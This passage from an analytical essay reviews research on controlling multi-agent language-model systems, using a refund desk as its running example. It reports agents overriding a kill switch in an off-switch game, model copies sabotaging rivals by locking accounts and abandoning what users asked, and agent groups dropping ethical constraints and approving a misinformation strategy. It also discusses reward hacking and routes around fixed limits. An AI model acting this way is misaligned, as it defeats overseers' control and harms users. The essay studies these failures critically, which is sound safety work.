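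A system with poor controllability can still be bounded. A model that always writes formally, whatever anyone asks, is uncontrollable in formality, but it is easy to predict and can never send a rude joke. By contrast, a perfectly controllable refund desk would do whatever the most persuasive customer wanted. Fixed code is an extreme case of a bounded system, since it may allow only three outcomes (pay, refuse, or pass the case to a person) whatever the input.

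### Must a controller understand what it controls?

An owner might try to steer the desk better by giving the controller a better model of the desk's customers. Manheim claims that control stays imperfect when a system is more complex than the model. He bases this claim on the contrapositive of a theorem in Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*.

Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event and the response together determine an outcome. They count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing always happens. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from the system's events S to its own responses R:

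h: S → R

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one response per event and drop the others. This leaves a mapping from events to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

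The theorem in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby note that other optimal regulators may exist that are not models, though they consider those unnecessarily complex. The mapping from events to responses can also assign the same response to every event. A refund desk that refuses everybody always produces the same outcome, so it is an optimal regulator by the paper's definition, even though its "model" of the customers contains nothing about them.

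Several later writers have questioned the theorem. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. A comment under the forum post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that many people trusted the confident title and the many citations.

Manheim's inference does not follow from the theorem. The correct contrapositive is that if a regulator's responses are not a function of the system's events, it is not the simplest optimal regulator. This sets no minimum complexity for the function, since it can assign the same response to millions of different events.

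Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement for the original good regulator theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if a given set of good states has a non-empty subset that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain simple machines that regulate successfully with no apparent model.

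A weaker version of Manheim's claim is still true. A controller must distinguish every case the refund policy distinguishes if it is to get them all right, because it will sometimes decide wrongly when two cases look identical to it but only one deserves a refund. It only has to add up the amounts, however, to keep the day's refunds under $2,000. How much a controller must understand therefore depends on the goal, and for some goals it can perfectly control a system far more complicated than itself.

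Conant and Ashby point out that a regulator that reacts to errors can never remove them completely, because an error has to occur before it acts. A regulator that reacts to the causes of errors can in principle prevent them. Their example is a cow, which can begin to warm itself when its skin feels cold air, before its blood has cooled. If a desk's controller learns only from ratings, it is reacting to errors, so it has to disappoint customers before it can improve.

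### What no checker can decide

If steering is unreliable, the owner might try to verify in advance that the controller will never do anything terrible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, asks whether this is possible for an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified. The owner would need to determine whether the agent will remain corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, over an unlimited future.

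Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent is safe. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does something forbidden if P ever finishes. A checker that could decide whether this agent is safe could also decide whether P finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. Nayebi extends the result to several proposed schemes in which AI systems help people check other AI systems, for example by debating each other.

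The result concerns arbitrary agents, whether they use language models or ordinary code, so it does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular one. For example, an engineer can read a 20-line payment program and prove that it never pays more than $100. A programmer can keep code simple enough to verify, but nobody knows how to do this for a large language model. A controller with finite memory has finitely many states, so its safety is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to search.

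Nayebi suggests restricting the kinds of agents that people may build, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on layers of detection and response. For the statistical option, he limits the check to a fixed number of steps, H, and claims that a randomised algorithm can then decide in a reasonable time whether an agent is safe. The algorithm simulates the agent many times for up to H steps, records whether it misbehaved in each run, adds noise for privacy and averages the results. If the average is below one quarter, the algorithm declares the agent safe.

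That test is weaker than the claim, because Nayebi defines "safe" as a probability of misbehavior of exactly zero, but an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would almost certainly pass if the checker ran enough simulations. The test works for deterministic systems, which misbehave either always or never, but a language model that samples its words at random can misbehave in some runs and not others.

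The owner could require that no simulation ends badly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one case in 10,000 goes wrong, the owner would need about 30,000 simulated cases without an incident. At that rate, a desk that handles 5,000 cases a day might still have an incident every two days. The estimate also holds only if the simulated customers behave like the real ones.

A checker can give exact answers for a fixed number of steps by going through every possible run, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of ten tokens.

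Nayebi also proposes building corrigibility in. The agent would get separate scores for deferring to humans, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights would be so unequal that success at the task could never make up for disobedience. For a single decision, he proves

chance of failure ≤ C × (ε₁ + 4ε₂)

where C depends on the weights, ε₁ measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and ε₂ is the largest error that the learned scores make on any history. Goodhart's law returns through ε₂, because testing can miss the largest error. The proof gives a useful bound only if someone can limit that error, and Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking moves into the quality of the evaluation.

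Even perfect corrigibility would not make the agent beneficial. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent always asks a human for approval before a harmful act, and the human carelessly always approves.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents may refuse to wait for approval even if the owner has established that each agent, taken alone, would wait.

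They build on a game with one agent and one human. The agent can act immediately, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how valuable its action would be, but the human does. If the agent expects the human to decide perfectly, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human will block the action exactly when it would do harm. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, waiting has a cost. For an agent whose belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues show that it waits if

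|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how erratic the agent believes the human to be. An agent that is very sure its action is good would rather not risk a mistaken veto.

The example with two agents is a firm that may run two advertising campaigns. Each agent can ask the manager, scrap its own campaign, or override the manager's kill switch and launch it. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with σ = β = 1. With these settings, an agent on its own would ask the manager if the average value it expected from its campaign were between −0.5 and 0.5, and both agents are just within that range.

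The table gives what each agent expects to gain, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 has a slightly higher expected payoff from waiting (0.49) than from acting (0.48). If both agents are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Neither agent can now gain by changing only its own choice, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one in which neither agent chooses at random. Both expect much less than if both had waited. Each acts because waiting would let the manager run only the rival campaign, which the agent believes to be harmful.

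The same condition for waiting explains the result when applied to what an agent adds while the other is already acting. For agent 1, this contribution is 0.4 times its own campaign's value minus 0.4 times the other's. Its mean is 0.384 and its variance is 0.32, which puts the limit at 0.16. The shared budget has reduced agent 1's uncertainty more than its expected gain, so agent 1 no longer expects enough benefit from asking.

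Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the values of two agents' actions are added together, the group is corrigible exactly when each member is, because the other agent's contribution is the same whether one waits or acts. Small departures from additivity can break this result. For example, if the limit for waiting is 0.5, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action would wait, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together takes it past the limit. They report the same failure with several other ways of combining values, including taking the maximum or the minimum.

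Two workers at the refund desk are close to the additive case when they handle separate customers, but not when they answer the same complaint, because the second refund is worth much less after the first. An owner could therefore make the desk safer by giving each case to only one worker.

The agents in the game choose simultaneously, can't communicate and have no controller, so it is uncertain how much this matters when there is one. Agrawal and colleagues say that hierarchy or communication could make the problem better or worse. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe two national cyber-defence systems that each gain 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Each will wait if it expects the other to wait, so a trusted controller could solve the problem by telling both to wait. In the advertising example, the controller would also have to stop agent 1 from breaking the agreement.

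An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), studies two agents that can always ask a human for supervision. In one version, an agent defends against an adversary, and the paper works out what the defender must believe about the game and the human to stay corrigible. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) lists corrigibility among the properties that a group may lack even if all its members have them, but it cites the proof by Agrawal and colleagues for this, so the claim is not separate evidence.

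### A limit that holds under every policy

The advertising agents can ignore the manager only because they can override the kill switch. An owner who controls the payment software can remove that ability.

Suppose the refund desk becomes so busy that the owner lets all ten workers send money. The payment software rejects any refund above $100, and it rejects a worker's twenty-first refund in the same hour. The most the desk can pay out in an hour is then

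10 workers × 20 refunds × $100 = $20,000

The maximum does not depend on the controller's policy, so it is the same for a language model, a human manager, fixed code or a thief who has taken over the controller. Calculating it does not require predicting or sampling the controller's behaviour, or understanding its customers. The halting problem is not an obstacle, because the owner has to verify only the payment software, which can be a short program.

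A pooled cap is tighter. The software keeps one running total for the whole desk and rejects any refund that would take the total above $2,000 in an hour. The total starts at zero, so it stays within the limit. The totals from zero to $2,000 form the kind of set that Virgo and colleagues use to define good regulation, one that the system starts inside and cannot leave, whatever the controller decides.

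Pooling also protects the owner from a controller that can start new workers. With 100 workers, the individual limits would allow $200,000 an hour in total, while the pooled cap would still allow only $2,000. Manheim's point about accidental steering therefore applies to limits as well as goals.

The guarantee depends on details of the software. If ten workers each request $100 when the total stands at $1,900, and the software checks all ten requests before it updates the total, the desk pays out $2,900. If the total resets on the hour, the desk can pay $2,000 at 10:59 and another $2,000 at 11:01. An hourly limit also allows $48,000 a day. The controller must also be unable to change or bypass the software. Manheim mentions the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an optimiser stays within a limit at first and later finds a way around it. A controller that optimises for good ratings and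 can't send more money might hand out gift cards or free replacements. Engineers have built systems with fixed limits, but only tests can show how well those systems block such routes.

A cap does not ensure that the refunds are right. A controller that is optimizing for ratings has an incentive to spend the full amount every hour, so the owner should treat the worst case as a likely expense. The cap can also be unfair, because if fraudsters file twenty claims at the start of an hour, honest customers may get nothing until the next one. A lower cap reduces the owner's maximum loss but lets fraudsters use it up with fewer claims.

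A cap on refunds also doesn't stop a worker from telling a customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use. The owner can limit how many messages the desk sends, but a single message like that could injure somebody. To block it, the software would have to judge what the message means, which a simple count can't do. The owner could have another language model judge the messages, but would then need to know how often that model is wrong.

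## Experiments on how predictable such systems are

To find out how often a language model misjudges cases and whether its mistakes follow a pattern, an owner has to run the system many times or rely on people who have, because neither can be worked out from theory.

### Forecasting the average result

Kim and colleagues compared nine models: GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. They tested each model in all five arrangements, from a single agent to a hybrid of controller and peers. The tasks came from six benchmarks (standard test sets) covering financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, web research, office work, software repair and command-line jobs. Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for the last two, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Multi-agent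 systems normally had three workers.

Compared with a single agent, the multi-agent systems ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse, and were on average 0.3% worse. The biggest gain came from a controller in financial analysis, where the questions split naturally into separate pieces of research and success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The biggest loss came from independent agents in Minecraft, where success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. Many of those tasks take only a few moves in a fixed order. In one example, a controller sent one worker to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every worker could already see. The most robust pattern was that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

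The equation that explained 37% of the variation in success has 20 fitted constants. A version with four, based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so the measures of coordination, such as messages per turn, added almost nothing. This is unsurprising because each arrangement had the same value of each measure on every benchmark, and the measures therefore give little information beyond which arrangement was used.

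The equation was better at choosing among arrangements. It chose the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone and 20% for guessing. But the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation's forecasts of success rates were poor on a benchmark that had not been used to fit it. It also chose wrongly for all three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each time it predicted that the hybrid would do best, with a score of 56%, but the hybrids scored between 39% and 44%. The best arrangement for each model was either a controller or a network of peers.

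In this test, the systems with a central controller were the easiest to forecast. The equation predicted that they would score 48% with each of the three models, and they scored 48%, 44% and 48%. It predicted 52% for the single agents, which scored 45%, 36% and 34%. Three models on one benchmark can't establish a rule, and the errors may come more from the equation than from the agents, but the result is evidence against the idea that a language-model controller always makes average performance harder to predict.

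A good score on one kind of task does not reliably predict a good score on another. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as controllers on 400 tasks of eight kinds. GPT-5.4 scored highest on six of the eight kinds. The small model Qwen3-30B beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, 69 to 60, but averaged only 25 across all eight kinds, compared with Sonnet's 44. GLM-5.1 scored 78 for reviewing research papers and zero in a treasure hunt. Most models were weakest at combining the workers' results into one answer.

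Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in this comparison both as a controller and alone. It averaged 33 as a controller and 24 alone, though it did worse as a controller at downloading files and at diagnosing computer failures. The gain doesn't measure the effect of having a controller by itself, because Haiku could also hand work to other models.

### What a checking controller is worth

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents under a controller by a factor of 4.4. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives a simple explanation of why checking should help.

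Suppose n workers each handle one part of a case, and each makes an error with probability p, independently of the others. A single uncorrected error spoils the whole case. Without a check,

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

One worker alone fails with probability p, so the amplification is at most n. Now suppose a controller catches and corrects a share d of the errors. Each worker's error then survives with probability p(1 − d), and

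chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ ≤ np(1 − d)

The amplification is now at most n(1 − d). When errors are rare, the controller multiplies amplification by about 1 − d. The two reported figures give 1 − d ≈ 4.4/17.2 ≈ 0.26, so d ≈ 0.74.

At a refund desk with ten workers who each err 5% of the time, such a controller would cut the share of spoiled cases from 40% to 12%. This assumes that the workers' errors are independent, that the controller is equally likely to catch each one, and that it makes no errors of its own. If the controller spoiled 32% of cases, the desk would do no better with it than without it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, so a controller that is another copy may miss them.

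As Banu also warns, 0.74 is not a real measurement of d. Kim and colleagues used three workers, so under these assumptions the amplification could not exceed 3. Their figure of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. Even that is puzzling, since independent agents do not coordinate. The differences in failure rates are far smaller. The average success rates imply that independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and agents under a controller 1.01 times as often.

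Their counts of particular errors are a better guide to d. If checking accounts for the whole difference between the two arrangements, then the controller caught these shares:

| Kind of error | Independent agents | Central controller | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting known facts | 24.1% | 8.3% | 0.66 |
| Contradictions | 16.8% | 9.1% | 0.46 |
| Numerical errors | 23.2% | 18.3% | 0.21 |

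A controller that catches only about a fifth of numerical errors (d = 0.21) would be little help to a desk that pays out money, because the ten workers would still spoil about 33% of cases.

How many false reports a controller catches also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a set rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could have noticed the contradictions. As the rate of lying increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

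### Whose failure is it?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, trace most failures to the controller. They built four systems with GPT-4o as the controller and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as workers, and sorted the failed tasks by hand. The workers' mistakes with tools accounted for 32.4% of the failures, and the controller's mistakes in planning or in choosing workers accounted for the rest. The researchers add that a controller often has to recover from a worker's mistake, which partly explains the controller's large share of the failures.

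Kim and colleagues found that better workers helped more than a better controller. On web research, they paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and tried each as the controller:

| Company | Strong controller, weak workers | Weak controller, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

These differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, though all three are in the same direction. The two studies are compatible, because a controller can make most of the fatal mistakes even if a stronger model in its place would make nearly as many.

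Models that are good at reasoning are not necessarily good controllers. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave controllers seven workers and 679 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 44% of the tasks, and GPT-5 completed 12%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, completed 7%, compared with 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. They propose that a model's own long reasoning crowds out its instructions and the workers' reports. In support of this, setting GPT-5 to reason less cut its token use by about 69% and raised the share of steps it got right from 25% to 30%.

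Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and also reasons before it answers. The newer GPT-5.4 was the best controller in the tests by Gao and colleagues, who hid part of each task from the controller and did not let it use tools itself. GPT-5.4 may be a better model, but the set-up may also have helped by giving it less to read.

### A curve for the controller's uncertainty

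Zhu and colleagues also tried to describe how a controller loses its way. At each step they measured the entropy of its choice of worker,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that it picks worker i. With seven workers, the entropy cannot exceed log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, which it reaches when all seven are equally likely. They then fitted this curve to the entropy at step t:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

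- The sine term is a swing between exploring and settling on a worker. A is its initial size, which they interpret as the difficulty of the task, and ω is how fast it swings. The phase φ is where the swing starts, which they link to the wording of the request.
- The factor e^(−γt) makes the swing die away. They interpret γ as the controller's efficiency at solving the task.
- The term β ln(t + 1) grows slowly as the conversation gets longer, so β measures how much the accumulated text confuses the controller.
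- H₀ is the uncertainty that remains whatever the task.

They justify the form of the curve by analogy with physics, comparing a controller that remembers its past choices to a weight on a spring with friction, and the accumulating text to heat that spreads out. The fitted β was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.87, and highest for DeepSeek-V3.1, at 1.37. These values seem to match the models' behaviour, since Claude's accuracy was still 40% to 55% at the third and fourth steps, while DeepSeek's fell from 92% to 22% at the second.

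The curve has six free constants, and the main fits cover only six steps. If each fit uses one average per step, a curve this flexible will pass close to almost any data. Some of the fitted values are also hard to take literally. GPT-4.1's swing has an initial size of 8.4 bits, three times the possible maximum. DeepSeek's swing repeats every 1.8 steps, too fast to distinguish from a slower one with one measurement per step. The curve also includes a logarithm that grows without limit, although the entropy has a maximum.

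The best evidence that the constants are meaningful comes from changing what the controller reads. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the workers' reports with correct ones, A fell from 3.16 to 0.49, and when they inserted faults, it rose to 9.85. Their interpretation predicts both changes. But the correct reports also lowered γ from 1.56 to 0.10, which would mean that good information made the controller much less efficient.

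The researchers fitted the curve again to runs of 12 steps, in which software also compressed the controller's memory. The parameter A changed to 0.89 and γ to 0.09. Only β stayed about the same, at 0.49 compared with 0.47. A stronger test would be to fit the curve to the first six steps and use it to forecast the next six. So far, the curve mostly describes data it has already been fitted to, though its slow upward drift may be real.

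The controllers' raw choices also became more varied at later steps. At the first step, controllers picked one of two workers 98% of the time, but by the sixth, the most popular worker got only 22% of the assignments. These figures pool many models and tasks, so the choices could spread out even if every controller were certain, because different tasks need different workers by then. An uncertain choice of worker also need not make the result uncertain. If two workers can read a refund policy equally well, it makes no difference which one the controller picks.

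### Accidents and consistent errors

An owner may care less about which worker gets the job than about whether the mistakes at the end all go the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose a customer deserves $40. One controller always pays $50, and another pays $30 or $50 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first controller's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Goodhart's law produces bias, since a desk optimized for ratings will keep overpaying, while errors from variance look more like a series of accidents.

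The study tested single models: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Each model usually answered every question at least 30 times, on subjects including science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

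Larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share from variance stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

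Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures on long, hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe there was no serious gap between the training objective and what people wanted, so Goodhart's law had little chance to appear. They worry that where such a gap exists, it will account for most of the error as models improve and other sources of error shrink. A desk run on customers' ratings has this kind of gap, so a better model might make the desk's errors more consistent.

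A controller could reduce variance by asking for several answers and averaging them. In a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. This works for judgments, such as whether a kettle is cracked, but not for completed actions, such as refunds the desk has already paid. Picking the answer with the best expected rating would instead turn random variation into bias.

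### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of a model can also behave too much alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. This is compatible with the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measured, because agents can agree on an obvious choice and still make erratic mistakes on a hard question.

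Such conformity makes each agent easier to predict, but disasters for the whole group become more likely. If 30 agents each make a certain mistake one time in ten, the chance that at least 18 make it together is practically zero when they decide independently, but one in ten when they all decide alike.

Anthropic observed agents that had to share a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. A controller could have given each agent a turn, although a few lines of ordinary code would have been enough.

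In another experiment, putting one agent in charge made little difference. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a "CEO" that the others were to take assignments from. The games were bad in all three versions.

The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

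This is only weak evidence that controllers are useless. The CEO's authority came from a prompt, and when every game is bad, it is hard to tell whether one way of organising the work is better than another. But it does show that an owner can't count on creating a working hierarchy by giving an agent a title.

In another test, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, while the facts each given to only one agent favoured the right one. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This suggests that a controller could do as well as the single agent if it collected every fact from its workers, but would repeat their mistake if it collected only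 their opinions.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

A controller can also create conflict by giving its workers instructions that they cannot all carry out. Anthropic tested this kind of conflict without a controller. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested.

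All the models began to sabotage their rivals. They locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own programs as somebody else's. The episodes ended in different ways. Some agents locked the others out, some gave up, some negotiated a truce, and some were still fighting when time ran out.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or didn't end at all. With Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, most settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. Episodes that ended in a truce were not always peaceful throughout. In some runs, agents based on the Mythos models locked out their rivals before reversing this and making peace. In several others, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for.

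The newer model's final outcome was easier to predict, but an owner who needed the program to keep running would also have to know the worst that could happen before that outcome. The agents could lock one another out only because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. Without those rights, the worst possible result of the same conflict would have been less severe.

### A controller the workers cannot see

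The workers in these experiments could find out about one another. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) examines what happens when workers don't know that a controller exists. In 365 runs, five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked under a visible leader, under a hidden controller, or as equals. The hidden controller edited the group's messages, and the workers saw the edits as updates to team policy.

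In a role-play about coercion in a shared house, groups with a hidden controller scored higher on what Fukui calls dissociation. With strict ethical instructions, the difference from groups with a visible leader was almost one standard deviation. In a second task, the groups reviewed a software plan with three planted errors, and every group found at least one, whoever was in charge. Fukui concludes that checking agents' output would miss the harm that a hidden controller does to their internal states.

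The experiment doesn't establish such harm. The dissociation score rises with the share of private notes and with certain protective words, and falls with sexual words. An agent told to work behind the scenes may write more private notes because it is following its instructions. The visible leader also distributed summaries under its own name, so the two arrangements differed in more than whether the workers knew who was in charge. Both kinds of controller intervened only at fixed turns, rather than deciding for themselves when to step in. Every group found an error, so the review task could not reveal a difference on that measure. Fukui registered the study's hypotheses before analysing the data, but after collecting the role-play results.

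The pilot runs with an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, may be more relevant to predictability. Over three rounds of the review task, the share of groups that found any error fell from eight of nine to five of eight to one of nine. With so few runs and no single agent for comparison, the pilot cannot show whether working in a group caused the decline. But an owner who had tested only the first round would have expected the system to keep working.

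## Experiments on what happens to the objective

Goodhart's law had little opportunity to apply in most tasks in the experiments above, because the score and the goal agreed. When they differ, pressure to optimize the score can come from a business goal in the agents' instructions, an automatic check on their work, or the controller's training.

### A business goal in the instructions

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to groups of agents with different roles and a common goal. Each comparison used the same model for the single agent and for every role in the group, so differences between models cannot explain the results.

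In ten of the twelve tasks, the system acted as a consulting firm and wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each task on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial got into trouble over discriminatory loans while pursuing the same aim. In the group version, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing, because role-play alone might change how a model behaves.

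A language model then graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. Here "ethics" means following Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better on business than the single agents but averaged 2.92 points lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. On a request to increase sales of painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and groups 3.42.

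The other two tasks did not need a judge, because Shen and colleagues could run the software the agents wrote. A project manager split the job into tickets for coding agents, which had to get one another's approval for their work. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping down both the average cost and the number of missed cases.

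In the sepsis task, a quarter of the patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. If a discharge costs 1 unit, a policy that treats every sepsis patient and discharges everyone else costs 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.75 units per patient. Sending half of the sepsis patients home lowers this to 1.875. So even a system that recognises every case of sepsis can improve its cost score by discharging some of those patients.

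In both software tasks, the groups again did better on the business measure and worse on the ethical one. They also found the cheapest sepsis policies, which missed the most cases.

Because Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that business and ethics conflict, a system that gets better at one will tend to get worse at the other. The groups may simply have been better at pursuing the goal they were given, but that is still a problem for an owner who cares about more than the business score.

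### How a group loses a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that constraints disappeared as the work was divided among agents. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections or searching the web, contributed to the same proposal without mentioning any. The single agents, which saw the whole problem, always considered the ethics explicitly.

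The software showed a similar difference. In 30 of 50 attempts at the news task, single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. In 37 of 50 attempts, the groups used a language model without such safeguards.

At the refund desk, the owner might tell the controller to keep costs down and treat customers fairly. The controller asks one worker to list every policy clause that allows a refusal, and another to write a polite refusal based on the list. Both do their jobs well, but the controller hasn't asked either of them whether the customer deserves the money.

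Some agents objected, but with little effect. In the consulting firm, the others ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. If an agent refused to take part, the rest carried on without it, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from those who had cooperated. In a group, an agent's refusal may only change who does the job, even though it would end the job if the agent were working alone.

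Reviewers did not solve the problem either. In one attempt at the news task, a coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket. Shen and colleagues also tried adding simple forms of review, but these did not close the gap. That would make sense if reviewers saw only the ticket, because they would not know to check for a constraint the ticket left out.

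A central manager does not seem to cause the gap. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consulting firm, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random structures. The gap did not depend much on the structure, although hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. This suggests that the harm comes from dividing the work, which a fixed-code controller or a human manager would also do. But all the managers in the study were language models, so the results cannot show whether a person would have passed on the constraints more reliably.

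### Which models show the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer Opus 4.5. The table gives the group's score minus the single agent's, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
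| News | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and groups nearly vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks, but so did the groups' business advantage. On the consulting tasks, a group of Opus 4.5 agents scored about as well for business as a single Opus 4.1 agent. Much of the older groups' business advantage may have come from proposals that broke the specification. On the news task, single agents and groups both became more ethical by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed the same.

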